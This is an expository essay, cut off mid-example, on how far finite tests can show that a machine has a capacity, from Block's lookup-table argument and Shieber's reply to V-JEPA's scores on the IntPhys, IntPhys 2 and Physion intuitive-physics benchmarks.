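In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes the worst case, a machine that converses by looking up its replies. He starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour-long test. Block imagines a large team that writes down every one in which the machine's side makes sense and stores them all in the machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next line.

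Block's machine would give a sensible reply to anything the judge could type in an hour, using replies that a team wrote in advance. Block says that it nevertheless "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the thinking happened when the team wrote the replies. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man plays brilliantly, but he doesn't need to know anything about chess.

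Block's machine would pass even if a judge could try every possible hour of conversation, so the problem is not just that tests are too short. The argument also applies beyond conversation. Block points out that an intelligent creature could have eyes that work like a film camera and deliver a series of black-and-white dot pictures. There are only finitely many such series of a given length, so a robot could look up what to do for each one. It could catch a sliding mug without any model of how mugs slide.

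One objection is that the machine could not continue after the hour ended, whereas a person could. Block answers that people couldn't go on forever either, since nobody would survive a five-hundred-year test. A follower of Chomsky would say that people could continue if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died. Block welcomes this reply because it appeals to the mechanism behind the answers, and his point is that the mechanism matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, takes the opposite view, that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in how it uses language, not in what goes on inside it.

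The more obvious problem is size. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's test takes about 100 sentences. That makes (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. This doesn't trouble Block, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But someone testing a real machine only needs to consider machines that could exist.

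### How much a lookup table could hold

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and asks how short a test could rule it out. He estimates that the universe could store at most about 10^184 bits, with one bit in each smallest volume that physics seems to allow, and generously rounds this up to 10^200. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2^c different conversations of c characters. That number passes 10^200 at about 670 characters, or 140 words, which most people could speak in under a minute. A lookup table for every conversation of that length would not fit in the universe.

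The required test length hardly depends on the estimated physical limit. A more recent limit of about 10^120 bits reduces it to about 80 words. If the original estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the test would still need only about 800 words.

But a judge sees only the conversations that actually take place, and a machine could easily store those. Shieber therefore needs a second step, from a sample of conversations to all the ones that might have taken place. He compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, it is unlikely that less than half of the board is red. Similarly, suppose a machine could respond sensibly to less than half of all possible conversations, and the pass mark for k randomly chosen ones is 75%. Then

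P(the machine passes) < e^(−k/16)

This chance is about one in 500 with 100 conversations, one in 140 million with 300, and one in 10^27 with 1,000. (Shieber gives one in ten billion for 300, which is too small by his own formula.) So a machine that passes is almost certain to have the broader ability. It must be using something more compact than a table of answers, because the table would be too big.

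This is a good reply to Block, but it works only if the judge chooses the questions at random and the machine's makers don't know them in advance. Shieber warns of the "cooked demo", in which a presenter sticks to topics that the program was built to handle. The transcript looks as impressive as one from a real test, and only the person who asked the questions can tell the difference.

A published item list violates these conditions. If a benchmark's 10,000 items and answers have been on the internet for a year, a system trained on internet text may have had all of them in its training data, and storing 10,000 answers takes almost no memory. Changing the names in the stories doesn't help much if the rest stays the same. For such a system, Shieber's argument applies only to new items that could not have been in the training data and that differ from the old ones in ways the system's makers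 couldn't predict.

Even a fair test shows only that the system uses some compact procedure, which may not be the right one. For example, the rule "people look for things where they left them" is compact and gives the right answer to every story in which nobody sees the object being moved. Block raised a similar possibility when he suggested combining a modest table with a bag of conversational tricks. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and leaves open whether some other argument against the Turing test succeeds.

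### Ten trillion stories

When scenarios are short, as in most tests, and built from a fixed set of actions, their number is finite but can still be very large. Suppose a story has ten steps, and one of 20 actions happens at each step, such as Ann opening the box or Sally leaving the room. There are 20^10, or 10.24 trillion, such stories, so a test with 10,000 of them covers about one in a billion.

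A machine could memorize the answers to that many stories. At one byte per answer, the whole table would take up about 10 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk, so Shieber's argument from physics doesn't rule out a table here. At 20 steps, the table would need about ten trillion such disks, and the argument would rule it out in practice. The table would be too big for a universe of 10^120 bits at 93 steps. Stories in free text reach these sizes in far fewer steps, because a writer has far more than 20 options at each point.

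Somebody would also have to fill the disk. A person who answered one story per second would need over 300,000 years. A program could do it much faster, but it would have to work out the answers, so it would contain the rules that the table was supposed to make unnecessary.

One in a billion sounds hopeless as coverage, but it is a misleading figure if the items are a random sample. A pollster can learn a lot about a country by asking a thousand people, and the size of the country makes almost no difference. Suppose a system fails on a share p of the stories. Its chance of getting through n randomly drawn stories without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident of an upper limit on p, we find the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

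(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

Passing all 300 items therefore suggests a failure rate below about 1%, since a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. For large n, this limit is close to 3/n. The last column of the table shows how many of the 10.24 trillion stories a system that passes every item could still get wrong.

| Random items, all passed | Failure rate is below | Stories that could still fail |
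|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 970 billion |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 billion |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 billion |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 billion |

Three hundred items would give the same limit on the failure rate even if there were infinitely many stories, so the number of possible scenarios does not in itself defeat a finite test. But three hundred items can't bring that limit down to zero, and someone who looks for failures on purpose, instead of drawing stories at random, may well find some of the 100 billion failures that could remain.

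The limit also holds only for the scenario distribution, the rule that sets how likely each possible scenario is to be drawn. If every combination of actions is equally likely, most of the stories will make little sense, such as one in which Sally leaves the room three times in a row and nobody ever comes back. A 1% failure rate on those stories is little evidence of the failure rate on stories that people would actually tell. Choosing a better distribution is also a hard problem.

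Even with a sensible distribution, an overall failure rate may not show where the failures are. Suppose the stories come in 50 equally common kinds, such as stories with a lie or stories with a mirror. A system that gets a quarter of the mirror stories wrong and everything else right has an overall failure rate of 0.5%. Its chance of passing all of 300 random items is 0.995^300, or 22%.

To get the 1% limit for each kind separately, a tester needs 300 items of each, or 15,000 in all. Even then, a system with a 1% failure rate in every kind would get a perfect score on about two or three of the 50 by chance. To be 95% confident about all 50 limits at once, the tester needs about 688 items of each kind, or 34,400. Someone also has to decide what the kinds are, and the quarrel between teammates wouldn't be among them unless somebody had thought of it.

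Perfect scores are also the wrong standard for a system that is supposed to resemble people. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked 117 people to answer items from nine benchmarks, mostly about social and moral situations. On average, their answers agreed with the official ones 69.7% of the time. Shieber's version of the test is better in this respect because it lets the tester set a pass mark that people can reach.

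### When a finite test is enough

For finite-state machines, a finite test can do more than bound the failure rate. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and its current state and the next input determine what it does and which state it enters. A bedside lamp with one button is a simple example, since each press turns the light on if it is off and off if it is on.

Suppose we know that a lamp has at most two states, and three presses turn it on, off and on again. It responded differently to the first two presses, so it must have been in a different state each time, and those are its only states. It responded to the third press as it had to the first, so it was back in the first state and can only repeat the same cycle. Three presses are therefore enough to predict everything the lamp will do. If it could have up to 1,000 states, we would need 1,001 presses.

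If we don't know how many states a lamp has, no number of presses is enough to establish how it will always behave. A lamp with a counter inside could work normally a million times and then stay off. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare makes the same point with a box with two buttons and a light. Someone pushes the buttons for an hour and finds that one turns the light on and the other turns it off. A very simple machine would do this, but so would a more complicated one if the person never happened to push the buttons in some special order.

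Edward Moore studied such experiments in 1956 and showed that an experimenter can work out a machine's complete behaviour from its responses if the machine has at most a given number of states, each state can be reached from every other, and no two states behave alike. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design*, turned the idea into a practical method for checking whether a program follows its design. A program can produce the wrong output, or it can produce the right output but move to the wrong state, which causes trouble only later. According to *Test selection based on finite state model* (1991), Chow's method finds every error of both kinds, provided the program has no more than a given number of states.

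The approach allows more than one correct answer for each input. Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines*, specify a set of acceptable outputs for each state and input, and prove that a program that passes their tests meets the requirements. So disagreement among sensible people about a scenario isn't the obstacle to a similar guarantee for folk psychology.

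The obstacle is the number of states. A keypad lock that opens after the right six digits needs only six states, to track how many correct digits it has received. But someone who wants to be sure that an unfamiliar keypad with up to six states never opens has to try all 10^6 codes. Each extra state multiplies the number of codes by ten. With 20 possible actions instead of ten digits, and ten states instead of six, the number of tests is 20^10, or about 10 trillion, the same as before.

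Nobody knows how many states a person has, or even what should count as one. A digital network has a limited number of states because it runs on a computer with finite memory, but that limit is too large to be useful for testing. A memory of 100 bits can be in 2^100, or about 10^30, states, and large networks use billions of bits. Chow's method also compares a program with a complete design, and there is no such design for how people understand trays, lunches or quarrels. Chow said that the method covers only the parts of a program that a finite-state machine can model.

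### What people can do in principle

The argument so far treats the human capacity as unlimited, but people's actual performance is clearly limited. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland raised this objection against Chomsky's followers, noting that hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although it repeats a simple construction only twice. If people get lost after two repetitions, perhaps there is no unlimited capacity to explain, and a long enough test could cover everything they can actually do.

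Fodor and Pylyshyn replied by separating competence, which is what a person knows, from performance, which is what they manage to do with limited memory and attention. People easily understand other sentences that repeat a construction many times, such as the nursery rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat, so repetition doesn't explain the difficulty. The difficult sentence overloads listeners' memory because they have to keep three unfinished clauses in mind at once.

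This reply is convincing about language, but in testing it lets anyone explain away a failure by blaming memory or attention, and then no result would count against the capacity. Such an explanation is useful only if it leads to a prediction, such as that people will do better with a pencil or more time. The same applies to machines. Ying and colleagues cite Chaz Firestone, who argued that a machine's performance may not reflect its competence, and Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who showed that a task's extra demands can hide what a model can do. A system that fails a story because of the answer format may still understand the story, and testers can check by asking the question another way.

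The argument about tests also holds if human capacities are finite. People can follow a ten-step story, and there are 10 trillion of those. A test with 10,000 items can include only a tiny fraction of them, whether or not people could also follow a story with a million steps.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had another argument, which doesn't depend on unlimited capacities. They pointed out that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", and called this systematicity. A speaker who builds sentences from parts can understand both, whereas a tourist who had learned English from a phrase book could know one and not the other, because each would be a separate entry.

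Testers can look for systematicity. Someone who can say where Sally will look for her marble after Ann has moved it should also be able to say where Ann would look if Sally had moved hers. A system that gets one right and the other wrong probably lacks the rule, whatever its total score. Getting many such pairs right is better evidence of a rule than getting the same number of unrelated items right, though a machine with a big enough lookup table would still pass.

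### How we know that other people understand

The argument that passing a test never proves a machine has a capacity seems too strong, because it should apply equally to people and would cast doubt on everyone's abilities. Nobody doubts that an ordinary adult understands false beliefs, though most of us have never tested our friends. Similarly, Shieber says that after an hour's conversation with someone in perfect Italian, it would be silly to claim that the person was only pretending to be fluent.

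The objection is right that we shouldn't demand certainty about machines, since we don't have it about people either. But a test result is only part of what we know about a person, and Bayes' rule shows how the rest matters. Suppose that everyone who understands false beliefs passes a certain test, and that one in five of those who don't understand them also passes, by using some shortcut. If we were already 95% sure that a six-year-old understood, a pass would raise that to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2), or 99%. If we thought there was only a 20% chance that a new kind of machine understood, the same pass would raise that to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or 56%.

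Many machines have had a chance to pass in some other way, for example by training on thousands of similar stories, and that is a good reason to give them a low starting probability. The same reasoning applies to people. A developmental psychologist who has told the story of Sally and Ann for 20 years can't show much by answering it correctly. Being different from us is not a good reason for a low starting probability. Block imagined Martians who behave just as we do but whose minds work quite differently, and said that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they were intelligent.

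### Looking inside the machine

Since many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, the obvious remedy is to look at the mechanism. This works for the lamp. Someone who opens it and finds a single two-position switch knows that it has two states, and three presses are then enough to confirm how it behaves. Both steps are needed, because the presses alone would not rule out other mechanisms, and the switch might have been wired up wrongly.

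Evidence about a network's internal workings could also help by showing which scenarios it handles with the same mechanisms. Brodjian and colleagues could set their network to a chosen arrangement of discs and run it from there, which makes it more reasonable to generalize from tests on some arrangements to others. The video models that Joseph and colleagues examined give less reason to generalize, because the physical information in them seemed specific to each task.

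A shared mechanism may not be a human one, because, as Ying and colleagues point out, a system could reach human-like judgments through internal representations nothing like ours. Block argued that looking up stored answers is not good enough for intelligence, but he couldn't say which kinds of processing are.

Large networks pose a further difficulty because nobody can read their mechanism directly, as one can with a switch. Researchers infer it by recording the network's activity on a finite number of scenes. Even if the network uses the same mechanism in all of those scenes, it might use a different one in a scene they didn't record. So although internal evidence can let researchers conclude more from a set of test scenarios, it also comes from a limited sample.

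## IntPhys and IntPhys 2, the same principles in new scenes

A system's failure rate on one set of scenarios can be a poor guide to its failure rate on another, even when both sets test the same principles. For example, V-JEPA, a video network from Meta, picked out the physically impossible video in 98.3% of pairs on IntPhys, a test suite that Ronan Riochet and colleagues introduced in 2018. On the final test of IntPhys 2, a successor published in June 2025, it scored 54.7%, compared with 50% for guessing and 92.4% for people.

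### Four videos for each scene

Both suites test machines with violation of expectation, the method that psychologists use with infants. A single pair of videos is unreliable evidence because the impossible event may also have more movement or a less familiar path, so both suites group their videos in fours. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a silver ball rolling down a path that a brick may or may not block.

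| | Brick on the path | Clear path |
|---|---|---|
| Ball changes course | Possible | Impossible |
| Ball rolls straight on | Impossible | Possible |

Each ending is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. A system that always rates straight paths as more natural will get the clear-path pair right and the brick pair wrong, so it scores 50%, which is chance. To get both pairs right, it has to take the brick into account.

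### Surprise as prediction error

Researchers can't measure how long a network looks at something, so they use its prediction error instead. V-JEPA consists of an encoder, which turns video frames into lists of numbers called features, and a predictor, which fills in the features of parts of a video that it can't see. In training, the hidden parts are random blocks. In the test, the hidden part is the future. The predictor gets the first C frames of a window of M frames and predicts the features of the rest:

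surprise(w) = distance between the predicted and the actual features of frames w + C to w + M

Here w is the frame where the window starts, and the distance is the absolute difference between the two sets of features. The window slides along the video, and the average over all its positions is the video's surprise score. The video with the higher score in each pair is classified as impossible.

The differences are tiny. In the IntPhys videos about object permanence, the principle that objects don't appear or vanish, Garrido and colleagues report average scores of about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. Scores for the possible videos alone had a standard deviation of 0.016, because some scenes are harder to predict than others. The rule works because the two videos in a pair show the same objects against the same background, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Within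 pairs, the impossible video scored higher by 0.008 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.006.

Judging one video without its partner is harder. The highest surprise at any moment works better here than the average, because it depends less on how busy the rest of the scene is. Even so, on a large private set of IntPhys videos, a randomly chosen possible video had a higher surprise score than a randomly chosen impossible one 19% to 30% of the time, depending on the principle. People's ratings of the same videos had error rates of 24% to 38%.

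### V-JEPA's scores on the older suites

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested a V-JEPA model trained on ordinary videos, such as cooking tutorials and sports clips, and on none of the test suites. The score of 98.3% means 177 of the 180 pairs in the public part of IntPhys. The result held on the larger private set, which has 3,600 videos for each of three principles. V-JEPA's error rates for pairs there were 0.28% for object permanence, zero for constancy of shape and 0.09% for continuity of motion. People's error rates were 12.5%, 14.5% and 30%.

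A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video still got more than 70% of pairs right on every principle. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can acquire intuitive physics through general learning, without the built-in core knowledge that Spelke and others attribute to infants.

V-JEPA's results on two other suites were less encouraging. GRASP uses simulated videos and covers more principles, including gravity and collisions. *Time-JEPA* (2026) describes GRASP's physics test as 2,048 matched pairs from 16 families of scenes. V-JEPA averaged 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real videos. A smaller version of the model reached 98% on GRASP's videos about support and 75% on those about gravity, but did not do clearly better than untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity or collisions.

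Untrained networks are a useful check because they have learned nothing about physics. They averaged 58% on the support videos in GRASP, so some of those pairs must differ in ways unrelated to support. Garrido and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to make InfLevel-lab easier. Its gravity and solidity videos depend on an earlier clip that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA couldn't use information from that far back, so they relabelled the videos as if every cup had a bottom. V-JEPA's accuracy rose, but so did the untrained networks'. In the videos that now counted as impossible, an object fell through the cup and bounced on the table, which is harder to predict than an object at rest, even for a network that has learned nothing about cups.

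### The scores on IntPhys 2

Bordes and colleagues tested V-JEPA and its successor, V-JEPA 2, along with two networks whose predictions are closer to the picture. VideoMAE-v2 fills in pixels, and Cosmos predicts compressed frames. They also asked language models that accept video whether the events in each clip were plausible. The table gives percentages of correct answers, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best language model tested, as an example.

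| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

For the main set, Bordes and colleagues report each system's best run, usually out of about a dozen with different settings. Guessing on the set's 506 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 / 506), or 2.2 percentage points, so the best of 12 independent guessing runs would average about 53.6%. V-JEPA's 53.8% is therefore about what luck would produce, while V-JEPA 2's 57.5% is higher than luck would usually produce.

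The held-out scores come from a single run with the settings that had worked best on the main set, but the held-out set has only 172 pairs. Random guessing would score between about 42% and 58% in 95% of attempts, and both V-JEPA networks scored within that range.

V-JEPA 2 did much better on one part of the main set, getting 75% of the pairs about continuity with a moving camera right (51 of 68). Bordes and colleagues warn against reading much into such small subsets, but luck alone would rarely produce a score that high, even if it were the best of many runs.

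The human scores also overstate how well one person does, because they come from a majority vote among three people. If the three made mistakes independently, each would need to be right only 83% of the time for the majority to reach 92.4%. Even 83% is far above any machine's score. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

Meta keeps the answers to the held-out set private, and developers can get a system scored on it only through Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*. Researchers who need answers, for instance to train a classifier, have to use the public sets.

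### What changed and what stayed the same

IntPhys shows plain scenes through a fixed camera, with simple walls that hide the objects for a while. For IntPhys 2, Bordes and colleagues made four main changes:

- They built the scenes in a modern game engine, with realistic lighting, shadows and backgrounds.
- In many scenes the camera moves. It may pass behind a barrier, or turn away from a box and come back.
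- Objects stay out of sight for longer.
- Each principle appears in several different set-ups. Where the camera stays still, for example, a rotating cup or a rising hot-air balloon may hide the object.

IntPhys 2 tests nearly the same principles as IntPhys. It covers permanence, continuity and immutability (objects keep their shape and surface), and adds solidity (objects can't pass through each other). All four come from research on infants.

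The new scenes seem to have been easier for people. Bordes and colleagues thought that the artificial walls in IntPhys had lowered people's scores. The human scores for the two suites aren't directly comparable, because one comes from individual ratings and the other from majority votes, but nothing suggests that realistic scenes confused people. If V-JEPA had the same general expectations as people, changes such as better lighting and the addition of a hot-air balloon should not have lowered its score by 44 points.

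IntPhys 2 is also narrower than its number of videos suggests. The main set has 1,012 videos, but permanence, immutability and continuity share the same eight set-ups, with different objects and backgrounds. The researchers rendered the whole suite in an hour and could easily have made more videos, but they kept it small, partly because they had to design each set-up by hand and more videos would mostly have repeated the same scenes.

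### Memory, vision or physics?

The drop may mean that IntPhys overstated what V-JEPA could do, or that V-JEPA has the right expectations but cannot apply them in scenes that demand more of its memory and vision.

There is good evidence that memory was a problem. V-JEPA did best on IntPhys 2 with windows of 16 frames at six frames per second, or less than three seconds of video. According to Bordes and colleagues, this makes most of the videos unsolvable, because the window no longer includes what was there before the object disappeared. They also gave V-JEPA a longer view of a very simple practice scene, in which a ball rolls behind an obstacle. Its surprise rose when the ball first came into view, but when the ball should have reappeared, its surprise was no higher for the impossible videos than for the possible ones.

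Cosmos had trouble with perception. When the researchers had it reconstruct frames it had just received, the ball faded from its output while still clearly visible in the original. Once the model has lost the ball, it can't register the ball's failure to reappear as unexpected.

But realistic scenery doesn't explain V-JEPA's scores. The main set includes an easy part, with bright spheres and cubes on a tiled floor, and a hard part with detailed backgrounds and everyday objects. V-JEPA scored 52% on the easy part and 57% on the hard part, and V-JEPA 2 scored 54% and 59%. Moving cameras don't explain the scores either, since both networks did slightly worse when the camera stayed still.

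That leaves the longer time out of sight as the new demand most likely to matter, but the evidence is mixed. V-JEPA 2 did best with 48-frame windows, which cover eight seconds of a ten-second video, yet it reached only 57.5%. A network may still lose track of what was in a frame it has received. IntPhys 2 doesn't separate short disappearances from long ones, so we can't tell from its scores how much memory matters.

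If memory was the main problem, V-JEPA's surprise should be higher for physically impossible events than for possible ones in new scenes where nothing has to stay in memory for long.

### A ball over a platform or a gap

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, ran an experiment with V-JEPA 2 that bears on this, although they were asking what prediction error measures. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stopping at the platform's height or falling past it. Only stopping on the platform and falling through the gap are physically possible. They made 256 configurations of these four clips and repeated them with altered colours. Each clip lasted only 48 frames, and V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 and predicted the rest.

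On average, the model's prediction error was higher when the ball stopped, whether there was a gap or a platform underneath. So the error depended on how the ball moved, not on whether that motion was possible. The pairwise rule therefore gives the right answer over a gap but the wrong one over a platform.

The researchers also tried to judge each clip separately. They chose a threshold on 24 other configurations and flagged every clip with a higher error as impossible. They scored the result by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of impossible clips flagged and the share of possible clips passed. It came to 80.7% over gaps, 27.1% over solid platforms and 53.9% overall. The threshold flagged about 69% of all possible clips, including every one in which the ball landed normally on the platform. From these figures one can work out roughly how often it flagged each kind of clip:

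| | Solid platform | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ball stops | Possible, flagged 100% | Impossible, flagged 99% |
| Ball falls | Impossible, flagged 54% | Possible, flagged 38% |

The threshold flagged nearly every ball that stopped, so a test that contained only gaps would have made V-JEPA 2 look fairly competent. The threshold flagged falls through a platform more often than falls through a gap, as it should, but the platform and the gap also differed in shadows and in how much of the ball they hid.

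This result counts against the idea that memory was the only problem, because the network didn't have to remember a hidden object for long. But predicting 36 frames from 12 is a long forecast, and the network may simply have continued the fall it had seen. Hristov and colleagues also used V-JEPA 2 rather than the original V-JEPA, which scored higher on IntPhys.

Their other experiments show more directly that prediction error can rise and fall for reasons unrelated to physics. The researchers took 192 videos of objects interacting, divided them into short clips, and replaced each clip with one of its frames, repeated. The error was higher on average for these clips than for the original videos, even though nothing moves in them and they should be easy to predict. Changing the colours throughout a clip lowered the error, although the physics stayed the same. The error is still informative,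 because networks that take an action as input made larger errors when given the wrong action. But a high error can have many causes besides an impossible event.

### Mirror images and videos played backwards

Many of the impossible events in these suites also involve unusual motion. An object that jumps from one place to another violates continuity, but it also moves in a way that rarely occurs in ordinary video. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a newer network's surprise rises when an object jumps to a random place. A network could react this way just by learning what motion usually looks like.

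Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, separated the two by flipping videos and playing them backwards, which keeps the statistics of the motion the same. A left-right mirror image is still physically possible, but a video that is upside down or runs backwards usually isn't if gravity or momentum plays a part.

On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise increased for upside-down and backward videos but not for mirror images, as it should in a system with some grasp of gravity and inertia. On IntPhys, its surprise increased only for mirror images. The result for backward videos may partly make sense, because a ball that rolls across a floor at a steady speed looks much the same backwards. But an upside-down room should look odd, and there is no physical reason for more surprise at a mirror image. V-JEPA got its best score on IntPhys, even though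 its surprise made the least physical sense there.

### Where in the picture the surprise occurs

If a ball vanishes behind a screen, the error should be high where and when the ball ought to come out. The usual score can't show this because it averages over the whole picture and many frames. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the region and moment where each impossible event becomes visible, and compared the error there with the overall error.

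For one network, they examined 150 pairs of simple synthetic videos. Both measures identified the impossible video in 47 pairs, only the local measure did in 24, only the overall measure in 19, and neither in 60. The measures disagreed in 43 pairs, or 28.7%. In the 19 pairs where only the overall measure was right, the network was scored as correct because of higher errors elsewhere in the picture.

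That network was a V-JEPA that Xu and Cai were training on video from cameras worn on children's heads. It was still early in training and was right on fewer than half of the pairs by either measure, so the exact figure may not hold for better networks. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs, but they could still give quite different results for other networks. On the continuity videos, a V-JEPA trained on another set of children's recordings scored about 80% by the overall measure and 54% by the local one, while the large original V-JEPA scored about 68% by the overall measure and 73% by the local one.

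In one IntPhys example, three of the four networks made larger errors at the critical spot in the possible video than in the impossible one. Xu and Cai suspect this happened because an object was moving there only in the possible video. If they are right, prediction error has a general weakness as a test of object permanence, because an empty patch of floor is easier to predict than a moving ball.

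Together, these experiments favour the view that IntPhys overstated V-JEPA's capacity. Memory limits probably account for some of the drop on IntPhys 2, but they can't explain why the error followed the motion of a ball in a short clip or rose for mirror images. Thousands more scenes like those in IntPhys confirmed that V-JEPA's near-perfect score held for scenes of that kind, but they couldn't show how it would do in different ones.

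### Information that the surprise score misses

A network with a low surprise score may still have information about physics, because its features can contain information that doesn't affect the prediction error. Researchers can look for this information with probes, the simple classifiers that Joseph and colleagues used to read out a ball's direction.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports probes on several kinds of video network, including V-JEPA 2 and diffusion models, which generate videos by gradually removing noise. On IntPhys 2, the probes scored about 55% to 68% when given one video at a time, while surprise scores were close to chance. But the probes did much better on IntPhys and InfLevel, so the features seem to contain less usable information about the newer scenes, and a better way of calculating surprise would not make up the whole difference.

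Hristov and colleagues got a similar result. Their probe of V-JEPA 2 distinguished possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 with 57.9% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for VideoMAE-v2 and 50.0% for simple pixel statistics. The same kind of probe was 97.7% accurate at identifying which of four colour treatments a video had received.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that a linear probe of V-JEPA 2 scored 41.2% on IntPhys 2, while a more flexible probe, which could compare different moments in a video, scored 78.4%. Given only a single frame, the flexible probe scored 17.6%. That is so far below 50% that the scoring must be stricter than a choice between two answers, so these figures aren't comparable with the others. The flexible probe was also trained on labelled examples of possible and impossible events, so part of its score may reflect what it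 learned from them rather than what the network had already learned.

Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2's surprise separated possible from impossible IntPhys videos better when its predictor used features from the middle of the encoder than when it used those from the end. They suggest that the middle features may tie an object's speed more closely to the object itself. If so, part of V-JEPA 2's IntPhys score depends on the choice of encoder layer rather than on how much the network has learned.

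In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) got the highest scores on IntPhys 2 in 2026 with a method they don't claim involves physics. They used four networks trained only on still images. They fed each video through a network frame by frame and measured how unevenly the features changed. In each pair, they labeled the video with the more uneven changes impossible. The four networks scored between 58.8% and 61.7% on the main set, all slightly above V-JEPA 2's best run.

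Internò and colleagues also report 77.5% for a majority vote of the four networks and 93.3% for a rule that takes the most confident network's answer. Both scores are surprisingly high. If the networks made mistakes independently, a majority vote with ties broken by coin toss would be right about 66% of the time, and at least one network would be right in about 98% of pairs. To reach 93.3%, the most confident network would have to be right in nearly every pair where any network was. The individual scores are therefore a safer guide to what the method can do.

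Internò and colleagues say that their method detects something that correlates with plausibility, and they don't claim that the networks represent or simulate physics. The method's measures are the same when a video runs backwards, so it would rate a cup that falls and shatters as no more plausible than one that reassembles itself and rises back onto the table.

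## Physion and scoring against people's graded judgments

Every pair of videos in IntPhys and IntPhys 2 has one right answer, so neither suite can show whether a system shares people's mistakes, such as conjunction errors, or their doubts. Researchers who want to test this need both the correct label and graded human judgments, which are the spread of answers people give to a scenario.

### Will the red object touch the yellow one?

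Bear, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Physion*, collected many people's answers to each of 1,200 short clips of simulated objects. The clips show eight kinds of scene, with 150 test clips of each:

- dominoes knocking each other over
- stacks that may collapse
- objects that may collide
- containers that may hold another object
- objects that drop and bounce
- objects linked together, such as a ring on a post
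- objects that roll or slide
- cloth that drapes over other objects

The question is always whether the red object will touch the yellow one before everything comes to rest. Contact can mean that a tower fell, a bowl held a ball or a ring was attached to a post. The objects touch in half of the clips. Bear and colleagues built the scenes from plain toy shapes so that nobody could answer from knowledge of everyday arrangements, such as cups usually standing on tables.

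Bear and colleagues recruited 800 people through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants, and assigned 100 to each kind of scene. For each clip, participants saw the first frame for two seconds while the two objects flashed red and yellow, watched 1.5 seconds of motion, and then answered yes or no. They got feedback on their answers only for ten practice clips. The researchers excluded 112 people who failed checks set in advance. Accuracy ranged from 64% for linked objects to 88% for rolling and sliding.

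### Clips that fool most people

On about 10% of the clips, at most a third of participants were right. In some of these clips, an object hides something that matters to the outcome. In others, an object is teetering, and a tiny change in its starting position would reverse the outcome. After seeing only 1.5 seconds of such a clip, people may reasonably predict what usually happens in similar scenes and still be wrong because this one had an unusual outcome.

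On a further 22% of the clips, between a third and two-thirds of people were right. If a system that always gave the majority's answer were right on half of these clips and on all of the remaining 68%, it would score about 79%.

A system that watched the same 1.5 seconds and got most of the hard clips right would be suspect. Bear and colleagues warn that it might have learned a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the right answer in these clips but has nothing to do with what causes the outcome. For example, the simulator might happen to place the camera slightly higher in clips that end in contact. Getting some of the hard clips right wouldn't be a warning sign, since someone guessing on 120 of them would usually get between 49 and 71 right.

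Another possible explanation is that the system had better information than people did. Bear and colleagues tested several networks that received the exact shape and position of every object from the simulator instead of video. The best of these came close to human accuracy overall, but its predictions for the hard clips were unrelated to people's. It didn't need a shortcut, because exact positions can be enough to predict which way a teetering object will fall. The networks that worked from video were all much less accurate than people.

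### Three ways to score the answers

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that match what happened. A second is the correlation between the system's estimated chance of contact for each clip and the share of people who said yes. Bear and colleagues also used Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two raters agree beyond what their overall rates of saying yes would produce by chance:

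κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a system and a participant answer the same 100 clips as follows.

| | Participant says yes | Participant says no |
|---|---|---|
| System says yes | 55 | 10 |
| System says no | 15 | 20 |

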